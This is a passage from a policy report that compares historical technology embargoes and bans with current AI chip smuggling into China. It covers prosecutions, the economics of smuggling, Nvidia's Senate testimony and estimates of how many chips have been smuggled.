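People could also link slower computers that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for one machine was 28,000, and called controls on individual machines ineffective for this reason. The American chip rule of November 2026 avoids this problem by adding up the capacity of linked data centres, as would the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

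An agreement between fewer countries was no easier to keep up to date. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, began coordinating their sales in 1984. In 1993 the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. The two countries were allies with the same broad aim, unlike the United States and China.

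### Brazil's ban on foreign computers

Brazil is a closer precedent than CoCom for a black market in foreign processors, because it restricted its own residents, while CoCom restricted what foreigners could buy. From 1977 to 1992, the Brazilian government reserved much of the computer market for Brazilian companies and practically ruled out imports and foreign investment for a wide range of products, according to *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, an economics thesis at the University of Illinois. A 1984 law, which Eiras (2025) describes, strengthened the policy. The policy was meant to build a national industry, not to address the dangers of computing.

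The Los Angeles Times (1987) counted 306 Brazilian computer companies, up from nine a decade earlier, in a market worth $3 billion a year. About half of that market was closed to foreign companies. SUNS (1986) reported that the American share of sales fell from 95% in 1978 to 50% in 1985, and that the US government threatened to retaliate against Brazilian shoes and clothing.

The legal substitute for foreign computers was poor. Almost all Brazilian microcomputers were copies of IBM's, as Jeff Seward recounts in a history of the policy, and critics complained that the copies were expensive and out of date. That gave people a reason to buy smuggled machines, and because the legal computers imitated foreign ones, buyers did not have to give up familiar software.

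The number of people who bought contraband is uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* quotes an IBM manager's estimate that Brazil had between 1.5 million and 2.5 million personal computers, and links the wide range to smuggling. But the article describes Brazil after it had opened its market, when smugglers were avoiding taxes. It is good evidence that Brazilians would buy contraband computers and that smuggling outlasted the ban, but it can't be used to estimate how much smuggling the ban itself added.

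Assumpcao writes in *Brazil's "Reserved Market" Policy* that by 1988 the government had to make an exception to the policy for foreign workstations because no Brazilian company offered an alternative. President Fernando Collor opened the market in 1990, two years before the policy was due to expire. Prices fell, but critics said that employment in the industry then dropped by 55% and that Brazilian-controlled research almost disappeared. Seward blames the policy's collapse on the industry's technological weakness and on Brazil's turn to democracy and freer markets. Smuggling may have made the policy harder to defend, but it was not the main reason for repeal.

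A government that restricted AI hardware at home would create a different kind of shortage from Brazil's. Brazilians could legally buy a slower or more expensive computer that did the same job. If the law limited computing power itself, a legal domestic copy would not help someone who wanted more computing power than the law allowed, so the most determined buyers might pay much more for contraband. Foreign suppliers would still have to offer something better than the old hardware already in the country. Brazil's foreign suppliers could do this because the protected industry was behind, but Chinese processors would not automatically have that advantage over American ones.

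### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In June 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, in which computers make enormous numbers of guesses and whoever finds a valid answer earns new coins. The combined speed of these computers is called the hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the hashrate from the internet addresses of miners who work together in groups called pools.

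Cambridge Judge Business School noted at the time that China's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate had fallen from about three quarters in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban. After the ban, the reported share dropped to practically zero in July and August 2021. It recovered to 21.11% for the period from September 2021 to January 2022, second only to the United States with 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

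The figure of zero was probably wrong. Miners can hide their real address by connecting through a server elsewhere, such as a virtual private network (VPN). According to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, the Cambridge data suggest that miners used foreign servers until they thought it was safe to stop. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the Cambridge researchers considered such a sudden change "unlikely given physical constraints". They had data from only four mining pools, but thought that hidden addresses had only a moderate effect on their overall results.

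If many miners hid for two months, both the collapse and the recovery were smaller than they looked. Such hiding had also distorted the figures before the ban. One pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang province, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance spread that pool's Zhejiang total across other provinces.

Even allowing for these errors, the ban cut mining in China substantially, but worldwide mining recovered within months. Miners who did not want to hide could move their machines abroad or sell them there. That result may satisfy a government that only wants less mining on its own territory, but not one that limits AI because it fears a catastrophe, since the danger would move with the machines.

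Mining is also easier to hide than training a large AI model, because a miner can split the work among many small sites that hardly need to communicate. The surviving fifth therefore does not imply that a fifth of AI training would survive a ban, but it does show that inspectors should not accept an internet address as proof of where a computer is.

### A graphics card that resisted mining

Governments could try to control hardware by having manufacturers build limits into it. Nvidia did something similar in 2021 for commercial reasons. People were buying so many of its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers could not get them. Starting with the RTX 3060, Nvidia added a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The limiter used both the chip and software, and Nvidia presented the combination as very hard to defeat.

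The Ethereum mining limiter on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 failed early because Nvidia mistakenly released software that removed the limit in some configurations, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the software, but other websites already had copies. The limiter on later cards lasted longer, although programmers found partial workarounds. They fully defeated it after about a year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

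Nvidia itself removed the limit in October 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then the limit hardly mattered, because Ethereum had stopped using graphics cards about a month earlier, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported. The limiter may have discouraged some miners in its first year, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of changes in cryptocurrency prices and chip supply.

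A smuggler has to move every chip and can lose any of them to customs, but once someone has done the hard work of defeating a built-in software limit, everyone else can copy the result for almost nothing. Miners also had substitutes, including cards that Nvidia had made before it introduced the limiter.

An AI limiter would be harder to design than the mining limiter. Ethereum mining repeated one known calculation, which the card could detect, whereas a forbidden training run does much the same arithmetic as a permitted one. But a government could demand stronger protection than Nvidia gave a consumer product, and could prosecute people who removed it. The mining limiter is a warning about relying on software in machines that their owners control, but it isn't a fair test of the best design a government could get.

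### Smuggling under a successful treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which refrigerators and car air conditioners used for cooling. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs before poorer countries did. The European Union banned most CFC production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime.

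This schedule made smuggling profitable. CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico, where factories could still legally make them, and $13 to $20 on the American black market, according to the Minnesota Daily. The new refrigerants available did not work in equipment designed for CFCs, and replacing or converting an old air conditioner cost money. American taxes also raised the price of legal CFCs. Prosecutors in Miami brought the first known American case, against two people accused of smuggling 100 tons, which the Justice Department announced in *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994). One Florida prosecutor ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among the contraband passing through the port.

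Officials estimated that smugglers brought 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, into the United States in one year. Officials had seized only 1.5 million pounds in all. At black-market prices, the year's smuggled supply would have sold for $260 million to $400 million. Down To Earth gives a similar figure of $300 million for the American trade, but both figures may come from the same official guess.

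Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade vary more. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the refrigerant industry, puts it at up to 38,000 tons a year in the mid-1990s, or 20% of legal commerce. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* cites 20,000 tons, or about 20% of world production. Russia supplied much of it. It missed its 1996 deadline and still had at least seven factories, which exported about half of their output.

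The treaty has still eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040. Smuggling slowed this progress but didn't reverse it, because the damage depends on the total amount released. If smugglers supply a fifth of the market while factories are closing everywhere, emissions still fall. Demand also fell as people scrapped old cars and refrigerators. Smuggling shifted to poorer countries when they began their own phase-out in 1999, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2006 that up to 14,000 tonnes of these substances a year were still entering developing countries illegally.

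A black market can therefore coexist with a successful treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency blames the staggered deadlines for much of the smuggling, since they guaranteed a cheap supply abroad while rich countries were running short. For computers, the equivalent would be an American limit on consumer processors that began years before a Chinese one. Like Russia's CFC plants in 1996, China's factories could then produce legally and would have eager buyers abroad. If both countries started together, smugglers would have to rely on old stock, hidden production or countries outside the agreement.

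### How the cases compare

| Case | Who faced the limit | Substitutes | Cost of evasion | Was the aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Buyers in communist countries | Soviet copies, years behind, and later Asian personal computers | Middlemen, delays and rival Soviet bidders | Largely for advanced technology, though Soviet inefficiency helped; not for ordinary computers |
| Brazil, 1977–1992 | Brazilian buyers and foreign sellers | Brazilian copies of IBM machines | Uncertain | An industry grew, then shrank when the market opened |
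| Chinese mining ban, 2021 | Miners in China | Mining abroad | Moving or hiding machines | Partly in China; worldwide mining recovered |
| Nvidia's limiter, 2021–2022 | Miners who bought new gaming cards | Older cards | Almost nothing once a bypass was public | Unclear |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Producers and users of CFCs, rich countries first | New refrigerants, mostly for new equipment | At least 6.5 times the foreign price in the United States | Yes, despite large-scale smuggling |

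The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example for supporters of a joint limit, but it could tolerate far more cheating than a limit on AI could. An extra tonne of CFCs does little damage, but a thousand hidden H100s might be enough for a forbidden training run. Smuggled chips also keep working for years, so a small yearly flow can build up into a large cluster, whereas smuggled coolant eventually leaks away.

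Under CoCom, the Soviet Union stayed behind in computing despite all the smuggling. That is the most encouraging part of CoCom's record for an American official who wants to stay ahead of China, but it would not reassure someone who fears that any country could build a catastrophic system. These two goals also require different thresholds. CoCom could stop controlling older computers because its members had faster ones. Under a safety limit, older chips would stay dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall while ordinary computers got faster.

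China is also in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that China sells technology around the world, can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports and can recruit foreign engineers. Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, so no country outside it had to worry about smuggled Soviet machines. This is one reason the Cold War offers plenty of precedents for smuggling American chips into China but almost none for smuggling Chinese chips out.

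None of the five cases involved two rival powers that each gave up a military advantage and checked that the other had done the same. The signatories of the Montreal Protocol shared a fear, as a US–China agreement would require, but no government could have gained world dominance by secretly making refrigerants. CoCom had a military purpose, but its members were restraining a common enemy and never had to let Soviet inspectors into their own computer rooms. Its controls also had exceptions, allies enforced them laxly, and a growing supply of computers was available from elsewhere.

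## How restricted chips reach China

Restricted American chips reach China much as embargoed computers once reached the Soviet bloc. A buyer who can legally have them orders them, and someone then sends them on. By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to US government figures reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

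Most of what prosecutors allege in these cases has not been proven in court. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but only about what that defendant did. None of the claims below rests on a jury verdict, and some come from customs data, tax invoices or testimony to Congress rather than from a prosecution.

### The usual route

A typical scheme starts with a front buyer, who orders chips or servers and claims to be their final user. The goods pass through a country, usually in Southeast Asia, to which exports did not need an American licence at the time. A broker finds the Chinese customer and handles the money and paperwork. Once the chips are in China, traders can resell them openly and legally.

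Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers rather than directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware explains. This leaves room for such schemes, because a supplier near the start of the chain can follow the rules and still not know where its goods end up.

| Case | Goods | Route | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of servers sent to China | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
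| Houston ring | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | The United States, then Singapore or Canada | One man and his company admitted guilt, two men deny it |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Alleged |
| Taiwan | 74 servers worth about $40 million | Taiwan | Nine people charged |
| Megaspeed | About 136,000 chips imported, an unknown number missing | Malaysia and Indonesia | Under investigation, no charges announced, wrongdoing denied |

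### Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

The charges centre on an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. At the defendants' direction, it allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan. From there they went to the company, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives a value for the diverted servers only from late April to mid-May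 2025, when at least $510 million of them allegedly went to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, though press reports often treat all of it as smuggled.

Prosecutors say two inspections failed to expose the scheme. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in storage in August 2025. According to prosecutors, the team was looking at non-working replicas, and the real servers had already left for China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly in place when a Commerce Department officer inspected that December. Treaty inspectors could face the same trick, but they could detect non-working replicas by asking to see the machines run.

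The indictment also suggests that arrests elsewhere did little to deter the group. Fortune (2026) describes messages in which a contact sent Liaw a news article about accused chip smugglers and said he was very concerned. Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. When a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests in August 2025, he allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and continued working with Chang and Sun.

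Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He must help prosecutors if they ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, so his part in the conspiracy remains an allegation. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

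### The Houston ring

One case shows how a smaller ring works. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

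The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, reconstructed the deals from court records. Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which says he falsified his identity and paperwork. The records contain no sign that Lenovo took part. In the first deal, he paid $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that hold up to eight H100s each and told Lenovo that the user was American. The boards went through Singapore and Hong Kong to a company in Shenzhen without much trouble. If every board was full, the delivery contained 480 H100s. Based on the calculations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, those chips could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month.

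In the second deal, a Hong Kong logistics company wanted to buy 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, and Hsu told Lenovo they were for an AI company in Thailand. Federal agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the ring then moved its goods through warehouses around New York, where Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer, had workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

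In May 2025, after a tip, an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey, and the government quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone connected to the Hong Kong buyer offered a $1 million ransom, and an associate wired it to a government-controlled account. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American branch of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the team that checked the goods before the payment. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

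The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Many of the chips Hsu had smuggled were H200s. That coincidence may help explain a problem that prosecutors ran into in a Houston chip-smuggling case, probably this one. It is harder to convince a court that breaking a rule endangered the country when the government sells exceptions to that rule. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence private White House documents about the decision to allow sales. The order threatened to derail the trial, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge soon withdrew the demand but delayed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported.

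### Taiwan and the smaller American cases

In August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. GZERO Media values the 74 at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At eight chips per server, the 74 would have more than two and a half times the computing power that Washington's November rule lets Chinese companies rent at one foreign site without a licence. The servers can weigh several thousand pounds, and the alleged smugglers moved them with forklifts and shipping containers.

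The Taiwanese case also shows that a government along the smuggling route can bring charges itself. American agents who investigated the diversion of computers in Western Europe during the Cold War often lacked such help from governments there.

On 1 October 2026 American agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned a small technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American AI technology. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, through Malaysia and Singapore. The arrest came at least 21 months after the last alleged sale.

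Some front companies are much less convincing than Supermicro's alleged partner. Prosecutors say two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Law enforcement stopped two further attempts.

Suppliers sometimes stop a deal themselves. In October 2023, one of three men who had allegedly formed a "GPU Partnership" ordered 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for a customer in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped that order and a later one for 500 servers. One of the three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, had told a partner drafting a sales pitch "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

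### Megaspeed

Megaspeed could turn out to be the largest case, but it has led to no criminal charges so far. The Singaporean company rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia's chips, about 136,000, by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Thairath Online summarises. More than half were from the Blackwell series, the newest at the time. Megaspeed's customers included the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and American rules then appeared to allow such rentals as long as the chips stayed outside China.

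Investigators want to know where all the chips Megaspeed imported ended up. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, since the company might keep chips in storage or at sites reporters have not found. GZERO Media mentions an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

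The American government was slow to restrict Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it would not sell to, and American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of parties that need a licence to receive US technology, until 23 November 2026.

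Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls. Commerce also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian branch. Alibaba called that listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

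The listing may also have less effect than it seems. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours tighter controls, pointed out that Commerce had not extended it to goods made abroad with American technology. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) explains that Megaspeed could therefore still buy foreign-made chips unless another rule prevented it. Those include most of Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The licences that Washington now requires for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia should close much of this gap.

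### Buyers inside China

Some restricted chips appear openly in Chinese records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were a small part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

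These totals are much smaller than the amounts in the court cases. The Supermicro indictment alleges 38 times as much in about three weeks as C4ADS found in three years of shipments. C4ADS counted only chips named in the available records, and it says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The figures are more useful as evidence of who buys the chips than of the size of the trade.

Tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers, sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. It is unclear where Sharetronic got them. A company would be unlikely to issue tax invoices for smuggled chips if the tax office wanted to stop the trade.

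Nvidia says trying to build data centres from smuggled products makes no sense, partly because the company will not repair or support them. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes like the Houston ring are unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier developers need. But he told The Wire China that quantities like the ring's 7,000 chips could still be going to research institutes or military users, who often run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia replies that China has plenty of its own chips for military purposes. Reuters has also reported, citing one unnamed American official, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

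Smugglers also have a reason to trade in high-bandwidth memory, because the United States restricts its export to China and Chinese companies need it to make their own accelerators. The prosecutions described here concern finished chips and servers, so they provide little evidence about memory smuggling.

### Why smuggling pays

Smuggling is profitable as long as the extra price in China is greater than the cost of getting the goods there plus the expected losses from seizure and punishment:

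P − C > T + q × P + F

where P is the price in China, C is the price outside it, T is the cost of transport and middlemen, q is the chance that officials seize the goods and F is the expected cost of punishment.

Chinese distributors sold suitcase-sized racks of restricted chips for about $489,000 each, at least 50% above the American price, according to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*. The American price was therefore at most $326,000, and the premium at least $163,000. If transport and middlemen cost $33,000 per rack, about a tenth of the purchase price, a smuggler makes money as long as officials seize fewer than about 27% of the racks, leaving punishment aside.

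Prices may have risen much further since then. A seller in Shenzhen offered a Washington Post correspondent a B300 server for $3 million, compared with about $540,000 elsewhere. At that price, a smuggler with the same proportional costs could lose four out of five servers and still break even. But this was only one seller's quote, and the server may not have existed.

In the Houston case, the government seized more than $50 million of at least $160 million in chips, or about 31%. At a 50% markup, that loss would have been slightly too large for the ring to make a profit. But agents had infiltrated this ring. Undetected rings lose no chips to seizure, so the average loss rate for the whole trade must be lower.

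The punishment people risk depends largely on where they are. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge, and Hsu faced up to 10. A buyer in Shenzhen risks nothing at home, and a broker in a country that won't extradite suspects risks little more than a travel ban. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks many smugglers are opportunists who have a legitimate trading company and notice how much they could earn. The threat of prison should deter such people more than it deters professional criminals, if they think they might be caught.

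Enforcement also raises prices. The crackdown of early 2026 doubled the cost of some servers in China, which increased the reward for anyone still able to deliver them. Legal sales have the opposite effect, so if Beijing had let its companies buy the H200 freely, smuggling that chip would be much less profitable. The B300 would still be worth smuggling because no Chinese company can buy it legally.

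If China itself enforced a joint limit, chips would be scarcer and so more expensive, and smugglers would have to hide them from Chinese officials as well as American ones. Buyers might not be willing to pay as much, because they could lose the hardware years after it arrived and go to prison for having it. A university could no longer list the purchase in a public contract. We can't tell from the cases so far whether the higher price or the higher risk would matter more, because in all of them the Chinese government had little interest in catching the buyer.

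### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to insist that the company's most advanced servers were too big to smuggle. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026).

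In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that he also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after being unable to inspect some shipments.

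The senators' questions were sharper because Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed, and did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. The affair began in late 2024 and was still going on when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation China has called groundless. Jensen Huang said he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her confidential information.

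Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said national security was still at risk and told Nvidia to preserve its records. Katie Britt, another Republican, attributed Huang's mistakes to arrogance rather than naivety, and her colleague Pete Ricketts wanted to summon Nvidia's directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

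These are accusations by politicians, not findings. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about Supermicro and Megaspeed, but they regard Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. House members who questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the day before the Senate hearing said he had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

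Nvidia has begun to change those controls. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and exports. It now requires customers to run software that tracks its chips. It has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Stopping these shipments is much more drastic than adding a committee, but it also cuts off honest customers.

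The new officers will make the most difference if they take over the inspections. Nvidia has long required buyers of its best servers to accept in-person inspections, but Nvidia and Supermicro often left these to local salespeople, who had a strong incentive to let the sale go ahead. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers, according to a New York Times report that GZERO Media cites.

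The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify privately to the Senate committee on 17 December.

### What enforcers can reach

BIS has more money than before but has lost experienced people. Congress gave it an extra $44 million to fight illegal exports, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The requested budget is still smaller than the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in three weeks of the Supermicro scheme. Employees have been leaving steadily since the start of 2025, and the administration reportedly forced out two officials who specialised in Chinese technology. Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List for about 13 months before it listed Megaspeed.

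BIS has the most power over large companies with property in the United States. In the year to May 2026 it announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went illegally to China. More than half came from Applied Materials, which paid $252 million for sending China $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods should worry any manufacturer, but a shell company with no money can close without paying it.

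Relying on informants may be a cheaper way to catch smugglers than hiring more agents. A tip exposed the New Jersey warehouse, and information from other traders started many of the Cold War cases. Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would encourage people to report violations, and he suggests paying them a share of the penalty.

The court cases probably overstate how much of the trade passes through the United States, because that is where American agents can most easily search warehouses, read messages and arrest people. They may never learn of a deal between a distributor in Malaysia and a buyer in Shenzhen. Investigations also take years, so indictments from 2026 mostly describe smuggling from 2023 to 2025. If BIS gets the staff it has asked for, prosecutions could rise even while smuggling falls, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the trade.

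## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody keeps a count of the chips smuggled into China, so researchers have to estimate the total from partial evidence. They can add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists report, work out how much traders inside China sell, or compare one country's customs records of exports with another's records of imports. Counting only the chips named in documents gives tiny totals, such as the 56 that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records, and every larger figure depends on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

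The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Epoch estimated both how many chips go missing abroad and how many are sold illicitly in China. The two numbers should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

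### Chips that went missing

Epoch started with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It left out attempts known to have failed. For example, it counted only the 1,776 chips from the Houston ring that it believes reached China.

Nearly 90% of the computing power on the list comes from two cases, and both figures are soft:

- **Supermicro (141,000 H100e).** This covers all $2.5 billion of servers that the front company bought, not only the $510 million whose diversion to China prosecutors have put a value on. They also allege that most of the servers went there.
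- **Megaspeed (111,000 H100e).** Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 it had imported.

If Epoch had counted only the $510 million and left out Megaspeed, the list would have come to about 59,000 H100e instead of 282,000.

Epoch accounts for these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the resulting total. In each draw, between half and all of the Supermicro servers reach China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips do. A further discount, typically 20%, allows for mistaken reports. With middle values throughout, the total falls from 282,000 H100e to roughly 150,000.

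Epoch then divides the discounted total by its estimate of the share of smuggling that has been detected, which has a median of 25%. Using the middle values, this raises the total from 150,000 H100e to 600,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch uses a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The estimated total depends heavily on the rate used. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical 200,000 confirmed smuggled H100e. Its last column assumes that China has another 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, roughly what Epoch's figures imply.

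| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | Smuggled share of capacity in China |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250,000 | 17% |
| 25% | 800,000 | 40% |
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 63% |

The same evidence could therefore mean that smuggling is a sideline or that it is China's main source of computing power.

Epoch argues for a fairly high detection rate because detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace years of earlier deals, whereas a customs search stops only one delivery. One reason to expect a low rate is that a single American export control officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

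Cases that have surfaced since April are a weak check on the detection rate. Greg Lui allegedly sold $300 million of servers. If they held H100s at about $25,000 a chip, the price implied by two cases on Epoch's list, they contained about 12,000 chips, or 4% of the list's total. Discoveries of that size are consistent with almost any detection rate, because investigators may not yet have found most of what they will uncover about 2025.

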